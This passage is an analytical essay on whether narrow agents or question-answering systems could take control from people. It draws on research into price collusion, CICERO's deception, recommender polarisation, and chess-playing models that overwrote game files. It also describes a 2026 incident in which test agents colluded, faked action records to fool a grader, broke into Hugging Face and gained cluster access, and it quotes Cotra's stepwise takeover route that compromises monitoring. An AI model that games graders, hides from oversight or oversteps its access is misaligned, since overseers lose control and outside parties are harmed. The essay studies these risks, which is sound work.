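In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple learning agents would discover such a strategy for themselves. They simulated a market in which each agent set the price of one product. The agents used Q-learning, a method much like the grid agent's, which estimates the reward for each action in each situation. An agent's situation was only the prices it and its rivals had charged in the previous period, and its actions were 15 possible prices. Each agent often chose at random at first, then relied increasingly on its estimates. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them how the market worked or instructed them to cooperate.

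Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the formula

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit the agents earned, πᴺ is the profit they would earn if they competed fully, and πᴹ is the profit they would earn if a single monopolist set all the prices. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel.

With two agents, Δ was mostly between 70% and 90%, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented. In one typical setting, it was 85% with two agents, 64% with three and 56% with four, a decline consistent with Drexler's list.

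High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that cutting prices would be profitable. So the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent responded by cutting its price too, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. When the agents gave much less weight to future profits, Δ fell sharply, which also suggests that retaliation was keeping prices high.

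These agents had only learned to punish low prices, and had no concept of a cartel or even of another firm. Freezing them after training would not have solved the problem, because an agent that had learned to respond to yesterday's prices would still retaliate.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for similar effects among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in about 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often or responding to rivals more quickly.

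They estimated that adopting the software raised a station's profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if it had competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted it, but rose by about 28% when both did. The increase began roughly a year after both had switched, which is consistent with the software slowly learning not to compete. The researchers couldn't inspect the software and had to infer who was using it, so this isn't proof. Still, if the software had only helped stations respond to changes in demand, a station without competitors should have benefited too.

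Other studies show that the result depends on how the agents learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices came much closer to the competitive level if the agents also worked out what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged, and updated their estimates for those prices. In 2024, Shidi Deng, Maximilian Schiffer and Martin Bichler found that newer methods based on neural networks generally produced less collusion than the kind of Q-learning Calvano and colleagues used.

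A 2025 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji also found collusion in simulated financial trading. The trading agents earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating. Sometimes they did so by punishing rivals that traded too aggressively. In other conditions, they had all wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable, so they held back without any threat of punishment. Narrow agents can evidently behave like a cartel even when none of them has worked out a strategy.

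This is far from political control. When drivers overpay for petrol, the money goes to the station owners, who decide what to do with it. They might spend it on lobbying, but then the people seeking power would be the owners. A competition authority could also order the stations to replace their software.

The agents also all contribute the same ability, which is setting prices. Adding another hundred petrol stations to the cartel might raise the price drivers pay, but it wouldn't help the agents win an election or defend a building. The pricing studies show that narrow agents can coordinate without a communication channel when their incentives favour it, but not that agents with different skills can combine them to gain power over people.

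### Industries that serve each other

Andrew Critch has described two scenarios in which AI systems with different roles take over. In one, the Flash Economy, a breakthrough allows several systems to become superintelligent within months. They agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting, and each runs much of the production in one industry, such as construction or electricity. Their developers have trained them to maximise production and trade.

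The first year seems wonderful. Many people get free housing, food and luxuries, and the systems influence the news to make the changes look even better. By the second year, people depend completely on the machines. Countries that try to slow down fall behind, and the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut them down. Production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but the machines don't.

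The Production Web reaches a similar end more slowly. Companies automate their work and then their management, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other. They pursue output without trying to win human approval. People have more time to notice and regulate them than in the Flash Economy, but competition discourages any one company or country from holding back.

In both scenarios, each system is responsible for one industry but has much broader abilities, including planning years ahead, negotiating, influencing the public and defending itself. If the systems were narrow agents, the economic part of the scenarios might still work. A steel agent could buy ore without understanding mining, since it would need only a price and a delivery date. A mining agent could buy machines made from the steel, and the steel agent could buy more ore to meet the demand. Prices would coordinate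 the agents without any overseer, and a growing part of the economy might serve only its own expansion.

Defending that economy would be much harder. The steel agent can't influence the news or stop soldiers from entering the mill. It also can't agree to divide up the Earth, since it has no concept of anything outside the steel trade. Like the narrow policing agent, it wouldn't resist new orders, though the mill's owners might. Other agents in the web could work as lobbyists or propagandists, but those jobs need much broader knowledge.

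A web of narrow agents would also have trouble with unexpected events. Somebody has to decide what to build when a new material makes steel obsolete, or negotiate after a supplier goes bankrupt. People could continue to do this work and so keep some control. If a general system did it instead, the web would have the kind of overseer Ngo describes.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control even if no AI system resisted them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence these institutions deliberately, but the institutions also have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to work. The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

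The economy shows how this might change. In the United States, around 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because the customer has also earned money by working. If AI systems did most of the work, much less money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

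Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to adopt AI even if they can foresee this result. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. AI systems are also easy to copy, and employers don't have to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for them. As people expect machines to do a job soon, fewer will train for it, which makes automating the job more attractive.

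The same process affects governments, which might normally step in. A state that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.

People can lose influence over the economy without becoming poor. In a hypothetical economy, households buy 70% of what is produced, and automated businesses buy the rest for their own operations. If household spending grows by 2% a year and the businesses' spending by 10%, then after 30 years households buy about 81% more, but their share has fallen below 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

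Drexler's earlier argument about strategic decisions is a natural objection. Competition may force companies to automate purchasing, but it doesn't obviously force presidents or legislatures to give up their authority. Governments have also stopped profitable practices, such as child labour, by imposing the same rule on every competitor. And if AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them for warnings and ways to prevent the loss of control.

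Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system obey its developers isn't enough. An owner who doesn't want human influence to decline may still have to choose between automating and going out of business. They also doubt that people could supervise AI labour closely, since it would be too fast, extensive and complex. Their argument is most convincing where competitors can move to whichever country has the weakest rules, and less so for a government that still commands an army and has time to act. They admit that the outcome isn't certain.

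The argument also seems to depend on general AI. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. People still had to decide what to calculate, and workers could move on to more complicated jobs. A single narrow agent would probably have the same effect, but a large enough collection of them, like Drexler's services, might leave few jobs to move to. People would then be needed mainly to choose tasks for the agents and do any work that none of the agents specialised in. These jobs might employ few people, who would have a great deal of influence.

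Whether gradual disempowerment counts as a takeover depends on the definition and on who ends up making the decisions. It would not be a takeover in Bales's stricter sense, because no system seizes power. It could be one under Clarke and Martin's broader definition, but not if a few wealthy owners still gave the orders, because most of humanity would then have lost its influence to other people rather than to AI.

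It is less clear whether narrow agents could take control together. Thousands of lending, hiring and purchasing agents could together determine which towns grow and what factories make, even though no agent had decided either. This could reasonably be called a takeover if people could no longer overrule the agents. Since the agents wouldn't resist, people could lose that ability only through dependence on the agents, competition or opposition from other people.

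## Have agents with narrow skills or narrow goals sought influence in practice?

The pricing agents learned to influence their rivals, but only by setting prices. There are two kinds of evidence about whether other AI systems have gone further, and people often confuse them. The first concerns agents skilled in one domain and weak elsewhere. The second, which includes the more dramatic cases, concerns general language models doing one small job, so it is mainly evidence about narrow goals.

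### CICERO

Meta's CICERO is a narrow agent whose one domain includes persuading people. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at once. Promises aren't binding, so good players need both allies and a sense of when to abandon them.

Anton Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO in *Science* in 2022. One part of the system predicts what the other players will do and chooses CICERO's moves. Another part writes messages to fit those moves. It is a fairly small language model that Meta trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

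Meta described CICERO as largely honest, since each message was supposed to match what CICERO planned to do at that moment. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this description in *AI deception* (2024). In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England its support there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, after an outage of about ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

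Meta replied that CICERO was purely a research project, with models trained solely to play Diplomacy. This is reassuring about how Meta would use the system, but it doesn't settle whether CICERO deceived anyone. CICERO could have broken some promises innocently, by sending an honest message and then finding a better move. That explanation is less plausible in the England case, because the agreement with Germany came first. Park and colleagues' definition of deception also doesn't require intent, only that a system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some aim other than the truth.

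CICERO may not have been especially good at deception. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO usually outplayed the people, but the researchers concluded that it did so through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

None of CICERO's influence reached outside the game. Its alliances were useful to it only for gaining territory on the board, and it had no way to contact the players afterwards. The remark about a girlfriend refers to the outside world, but CICERO was probably reproducing the kind of excuse that human players make. Still, the case shows that knowing how people behave in one setting can be enough to manipulate them, even without a broad understanding of people.

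### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which video or post a user sees next. Its only data may be what each user has seen and clicked on, but if it changed users' preferences, it could influence much of what they do off the platform, including how they vote, shop and raise their children. Whether such systems *learn* to change people's preferences is a separate question from whether they happen to do so.

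In theory, narrow agents have a reason to seek influence. Suppose a user clicks on half of the moderate videos a system recommends, but on only 30% of extreme videos at first and 80% after watching five of them. Over 20 recommendations, a system that shows only moderate videos gets 10 clicks on average. A system that shows only extreme ones gets 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.8 = 13.5. Changing the user's behaviour in this way produces more clicks over any run of nine or more recommendations. A system that maximises only the next click would never start, because the user is less likely to click on the first extreme video than on a moderate one.

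Like the grid agent with its button, the system could learn this by trial and error, without any concept of a preference. Making the system short-sighted may not fully solve the problem either. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found that the incentive can return if an outer process keeps choosing between versions of such a system based on how well they perform over time.

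Simulations have produced the predicted behaviour. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users with political leanings. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then cater to the views it had created. Because Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the rules by which their users became polarised, the result shows that a simple learner will exploit an opportunity to polarise users if one exists, but not how easily real people's views change.

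Field experiments have found mixed effects of social media feeds on political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In a similar experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) reported that users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, while users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's X feeds for ten days to show either more or less of the hostile political content, which shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

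So a recommender can probably change some people's political views, at least a little. None of these experiments shows that a system learned to do so because the changed users were more profitable. A feed could move people to the right because conservative posts were attracting more clicks that year. Researchers would need the platforms' cooperation to separate the two explanations, because they would have to compare systems that differ only in how far into the future their training counts rewards.

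Recommenders therefore come closer than CICERO to being narrow systems with influence outside their domain. But a recommender can use that influence only to get more clicks. It can't enlist the voters it has influenced to protect it, and its owner can replace it at any time.

### Language models told to win at chess

In an experiment published in 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave general language models the very narrow goal of beating Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Each model could enter commands on the computer where the game was running. The commands were meant for making moves, but they also let the model look at and alter the game's files.

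Some models interfered with the game. Typically, a model that expected to lose would overwrite the file recording the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 45 of 122 games (37%) and won 7 of them that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 of 74 games (15%). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only when the researchers also told them that normal play wouldn't work.

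The set-up encouraged this to some extent. The models were told to win against an opponent they could hardly beat, and no explicit rule forbade altering files. The behaviour could be called a misreading of the task, but a system could make that mistake only if it knew what files were and that a chess program might store its position in one.

Stockfish had the same goal as the language models and was much better at chess, but it could neither cheat nor detect that its opponent had. When a model changed the position, Stockfish played on from the new one. This contrast supports the earlier argument that an agent's world model matters more than how narrow its goal is. However, the language models gained only trivial influence, by taking control of a text file in an experiment designed for the purpose.

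### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, general models with a similarly narrow goal broke into a real company, Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the developer's account. The only independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

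The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent one program to break into. The agent must use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, and the instructions stated that any other route would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't work. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

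OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of those stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found an unapproved way to leave messages for other agents. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

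Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how a flag had been obtained, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would make this check. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool it, including ways to fake the record of their own actions.

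The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. By 12 July, they had run commands on dozens of its servers and taken full control of one. Early that morning, most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

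### What the agents were after

The agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the answers to their tasks, although most commentators thought they were after those answers when the incident first became public. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from that period, gives that early explanation. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrected Platformer's earlier reporting after the independent investigation.

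Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and sorted the reasons that appeared in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
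| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive. This figure is rough, because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the agents by motive and didn't have time to check its work carefully. They also note that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

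Two-thirds of the agents were apparently interested in infrastructure or login details, which resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. This is probably the best evidence so far that a narrow goal can lead a general system to seek influence well outside its task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do.

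The agents showed much less interest in survival. Several volunteered for experiments that would help the group learn how the grader worked but were likely to ruin their own runs. One with a very large budget of remaining work hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero. This fits the earlier calculation about off switches, since these agents believed they had already spoiled their scores by seeing the flag too early, but it doesn't explain why they helped the others. OpenAI thinks the unapproved communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams.

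The agents also made little effort to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, but these were small tests of a method for deceiving the grader. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human detection. But they also found no agent that tried to warn anyone, although between three and six considered it in about 1,300 transcripts.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. Another agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. It is odd for agents to have such scruples during a break-in, but a system that knew only about software could not have had them.

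An agent that could only hack would probably not have behaved this way. It couldn't have read the paper that gave the others both the shortcut to the flag and their false belief about the grader. It wouldn't have known that Hugging Face might have useful records. It might have stumbled on the other agents' messages, but it couldn't have recruited volunteers or argued with them. It would most likely have kept failing at an impossible task until its budget ran out.

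### A company's failure or the agents'?

Some critics think describing the agents' motives is a mistake. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blames OpenAI for switching off its own safeguards and building a poor test environment. She argues that talk of unstoppable machines works as advertising and pushes lawmakers towards kill switches, when they should require incident reports and audits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says the company benefits from a story in which its models have autonomy and intent that they actually lack. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) warns that words such as "wanting" and "understanding" carry assumptions about sentience.

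OpenAI's own findings support much of the criticism. It reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI wasn't using its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, on the original tests, but that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

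But a badly built test environment explains only why the agents could get out, not why so many of them did. Klonick was also writing in July, before either of the detailed reports came out. Astral Codex Ten makes the opposing case, that an AI system doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted is exactly what researchers have always meant by misalignment. This argument doesn't require that the agents felt anything.

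Other tests have produced similar behaviour at very different rates. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page that campaigns for more attention to these incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. Much of the difference is probably due to how the tests were set up, so neither figure measures how often such agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

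### From a test score to a takeover

The argument is that an agent concerned with a test score could end up controlling the world because the score is only as secure as the process that assigns it. The agent has a reason to influence the grader, then the computers on which the grader runs, and then anyone who could correct the result. A weak agent scores best by doing the task, but a sufficiently capable one might score best by making sure that nobody can ever mark it down.

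Companies plan to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A post on Redwood Research's blog raises the more immediate worry that, unless something changes, the systems that begin this work will have the same kind of misalignment as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Cotra thinks the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the passages that Platformer quotes, she describes how the remaining steps might go:

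1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to do this within six months.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to keep those models loyal to it.
3. They compromise the company's security and monitoring, which makes the operation harder to find.
4. The operation keeps expanding through the company's systems, and in the end it could take over the company.

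A commenter on the Redwood Research post called the route from score-seeking to takeover a coherent threat model, but said the incident had not established it. People have inferred score-seeking from the agents' behaviour. The agents were extremely persistent in a single hacking test, but this does not show that they had an objective that lasted across contexts or a durable drive for power.

The August reports, published after the commenter wrote, clarified which models were involved and what they were trying to do, but the main objection still stands. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded all three questions.

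The agents' short time horizon is another reason for doubt, since each agent's task ended when it submitted an answer. But a group can pursue a plan for longer than any of its members exists if each one is willing to help the next, and these agents did pass work on. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others.

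Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This may be the most relevant part of the incident, but it is also the least understood, and nobody outside OpenAI has published an investigation of it. 80,000 Hours reports that these agents had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, but had found login keys that the earlier group left behind. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up lasting copies of themselves there, though he doubts that they did.

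On the published evidence, general agents with a narrow goal have sought unauthorised access, shared it, and used it against an outside company. Nobody has shown them trying to keep that access after the test ended. Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI system that misbehaves from one that has gone rogue, meaning it has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that distinction, the Hugging Face attack was misbehaviour on a very large scale.

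### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

So far, the narrow goal has come from a user's instruction. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a developer who instead trains a model on only one task, hoping to contain any problems, may not keep them within that task.

Researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered that AI systems should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and about 6% on a broader set that they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

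The flawed code alone did not cause the change. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on those examples did not become misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code caused the misalignment. A model that learns to harm users secretly in one way may be learning to act like an assistant that would harm them in other ways.

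Later experiments have repeated the effect with other models and tasks:

- Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small language models.
- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and largely controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed it.
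- Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks from the company's own training. When they then asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid's experiment is the most relevant to influence because the model acted against people trying to detect its cheating. In the other experiments, the models mostly just said alarming things. MacDiarmid's result is also relevant to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to its internal model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the hacking test.

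Learning to cheat does not inevitably lead to wider misbehaviour. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Like saying the code was for a security class in Betley's control experiment, the instruction changed what the cheating implied about the kind of assistant the model was.

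These findings suggest a risk in making a specialised agent by giving a general model extra training in one skill. The model still has other abilities, and the training may change how it uses them in ways that tests of the skill would never reveal. A system that has only ever had one skill doesn't carry this risk. A chess engine trained to lose on purpose would play terrible chess, but it has no other behaviour for the training to change.

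## Why are non-agentic systems thought unlikely to take control?

Clarke and Martin reject takeover by non-agentic systems in a single sentence of a footnote. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To take control of the future, a system has to plan for it.
2. Non-agentic systems are, by definition, worse than people at planning for the future.
3. So non-agentic systems will not take control of the future.

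The argument seems right for AlphaFold, which doesn't plan. It is less obviously right for a system that knows as much as a general agent but only answers questions. Whether it covers such systems matters because some researchers want to build them, expecting them to be safe.

### How much the definition does

The second premise is true only because Clarke and Martin treat skill at planning as part of agency. A navigation app plans journeys better than most drivers, but it does not pursue the goal of getting anyone there. Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example in 2012, when he proposed that developers build "tool AI" instead of agents. A far more powerful tool might plan a company merger or a military campaign in the same way, then do nothing until someone asked it another question.

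Clarke and Martin's argument doesn't cover this tool, because their definition of "non-agentic" excludes systems that plan superbly. If an agent is instead something that pursues goals, which is the more common definition, the tool is non-agentic and the second premise is false.

One argument is that a system that prefers no outcome to any other has no reason to take control, however well it could plan a coup. A navigation app, for example, will not try to stop anyone from deleting it. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of the goal from one action to the next, which a system that starts afresh with every question lacks.

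Clarke and Martin's definition of takeover also excludes systems with no goals, because it requires the AI systems in charge to have undesirable ones. Suppose a government routinely adopted whichever policy a forecasting system rated most likely to succeed. If the forecasts were bad, the country would be badly run, and its ministers might have forgotten how to make decisions themselves. But no AI system would be steering the country towards a goal of its own, and the ministers could stop using the forecasts.

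The argument from motive seems sound for a system that really pursues no goals. Most objections are that a powerful question-answerer might start pursuing goals, or that people might give it some.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. Suppose an AI forecaster publishes the chance that Alice will beat Bob in an election. With no forecast, her chance would be 65%. But donors and volunteers react to what they read:

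| Published chance that Alice wins | Reaction | Her actual chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Alice's donors and volunteers give up | 20% |
| 40% to 60% | Both sides campaign hard | 50% |
| Above 60% | Bob's donors and volunteers give up | 80% |

Whether the forecast was 20%, 50% or 80%, it would be exactly right once people had read it. Researchers call such a forecast self-fulfilling, or a fixed point. The forecaster could be perfectly accurate and still largely decide who wins.

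It might also score better with some of these forecasts than with others. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the result (1 if Alice wins, 0 if she loses). On average, this error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.16 for either of the others. A system that minimised its error would therefore avoid forecasting a close race, and so prevent one, but its average error would be the same whichever candidate it forecast to win.

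The forecast with the best score may not be accurate. Suppose each percentage point the system adds to its forecast above 80% raises Alice's actual chance by a quarter of a point. If the system forecasts 95%, her chance becomes about 84%, and the average error falls from 0.160 to 0.149. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the election more lopsided and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows more generally that, under reasonable assumptions about how the world reacts, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-fulfilling.

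A forecasting system that influenced voters to improve its score would be pursuing a goal in the world, so it would no longer be non-agentic. Ordinary training doesn't reward it for pursuing that goal. If it learns only from past elections, its forecasts can't change the results. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways the incentive could return. The system might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Economic competition could also favour systems that influence outcomes, for instance if customers kept buying from the companies with the best records, and some of those companies had good records because people's belief in their forecasts helped make them come true.

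Bengio and colleagues propose asking the forecaster about a world that its prediction does not affect, such as one in which somebody deletes the answer before anyone reads it. The forecaster would then answer 65%, and no other number would score better. Another copy of the system, which could not change that answer, could judge whether publishing it would do harm.

One objection is that this describes a world in which nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the people who ask a question will read the answer. Publishing 65% would raise Alice's chance to 80%, so the forecast would be wrong as soon as it appeared. Heitzig worries that a system with several self-fulfilling answers available has to choose between them, and could learn to choose those that lead to outcomes it prefers. He doesn't object to answers influencing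 people, since people ask questions in order to be influenced.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range set by a fixed rule. For simple questions like this one, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the value people would reach by repeatedly publishing and correcting the forecast. In this election, the range is 65% to 80%, which leaves out 20% and 50%, although those forecasts would also have come true. His variant that includes every self-fulfilling value would give a range of 20% to 80% here, which is too wide to be of much use.

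*Joint Scoring Rules* mentions another approach, including the reaction in the question. One could ask for Alice's chance if Bob's donors give up, and separately for her chance if they don't. The answer can't affect either figure by changing what the donors do, because the question already specifies that. Somebody would still have to judge which reaction to expect.

Forecasts would still change elections under all of these schemes, but the schemes are meant to prevent the system from choosing what that change is. Without that choice, it can't use its answers to pursue a hidden goal.

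### From answers to actions

Someone can turn a question-answerer into an agent without altering it at all. A short program is enough:

1. It asks the system what to do next to achieve some goal.
2. It carries out the answer.
3. It adds the result to a record.
4. It sends the goal and the record back with the next question.

The user provides the goal, the record serves as memory, and the program can act. Bengio and colleagues list this combination among the ways people could misuse their proposed system, and note that someone might create it inadvertently.

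When a question-answering system is built into an agent, it is only a part of that agent, so any resulting takeover would still be a takeover by an agent. But this makes it much less reassuring that non-agentic systems are unlikely to take control, because turning a safe system into a dangerous one might take only an afternoon of programming. If the question-answering system had broad knowledge, the result would be a general agent.

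Answers can also be dangerous when a person carries them out. Suppose the owner of a chain of shops asks a system for the plan most likely to maximise profit over ten years. The best plan might include making the ordering software very hard to replace, because interruptions cost money, and the owner might follow it without noticing what that step was for. The system could propose this without any wish to survive, because plans that work often involve keeping control of things. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back instrumental goals, even in a system that never had a reward to maximise.

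A non-agentic predictor can serve as a guardrail. Before a program carries out an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause certain harms, and the program stops if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and other controls would check the patch independently.

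A predictor with no preference about the outcome has no motive to approve a bad patch, but it could still fail to recognise one. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a predictor used as a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They also accept that bad actors could build an agent without the guardrail. No design for the predictor can prevent that, and they look to security measures and law instead.

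### Can agency appear in training?

Developers who wanted a system that only answers questions might still end up with an agent, even if nobody misused the system. Language models may learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote their training text, and further training on human feedback rewards them for affecting readers in certain ways. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, since doing so did not help with the tasks their users had set.

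Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would avoid both problems. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If one plausible theory implies that a drug is safe and another implies that it is deadly, the answer reflects both instead of betting on one. The system would have very broad knowledge, so its safety could not come from being narrow. It would have to come from safeguards against agency:

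| Safeguard | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The training data record that someone wrote a statement, not that it is true | The system learns to explain what people say, not to imitate it | Nobody has yet published a complete method for doing this |
| Training uses only fixed data and never the effects of an answer | No answer earns a reward for changing the world | Developers who chose new versions by their effects would undo this |
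| Each question has one correct probability | The system has no choice of answers | Real training only approximates that probability |
| The system keeps no memory between questions | It has nowhere to store a goal | Users can supply a memory, as in the loop above |
| Simpler theories get more weight | Hidden goals make a theory longer | A hidden goal might add little length |

The safeguard that each question has only one correct answer fails if a question contradicts itself. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. A hidden goal could then influence the answer without making it less correct, so the system has to detect and refuse such questions.

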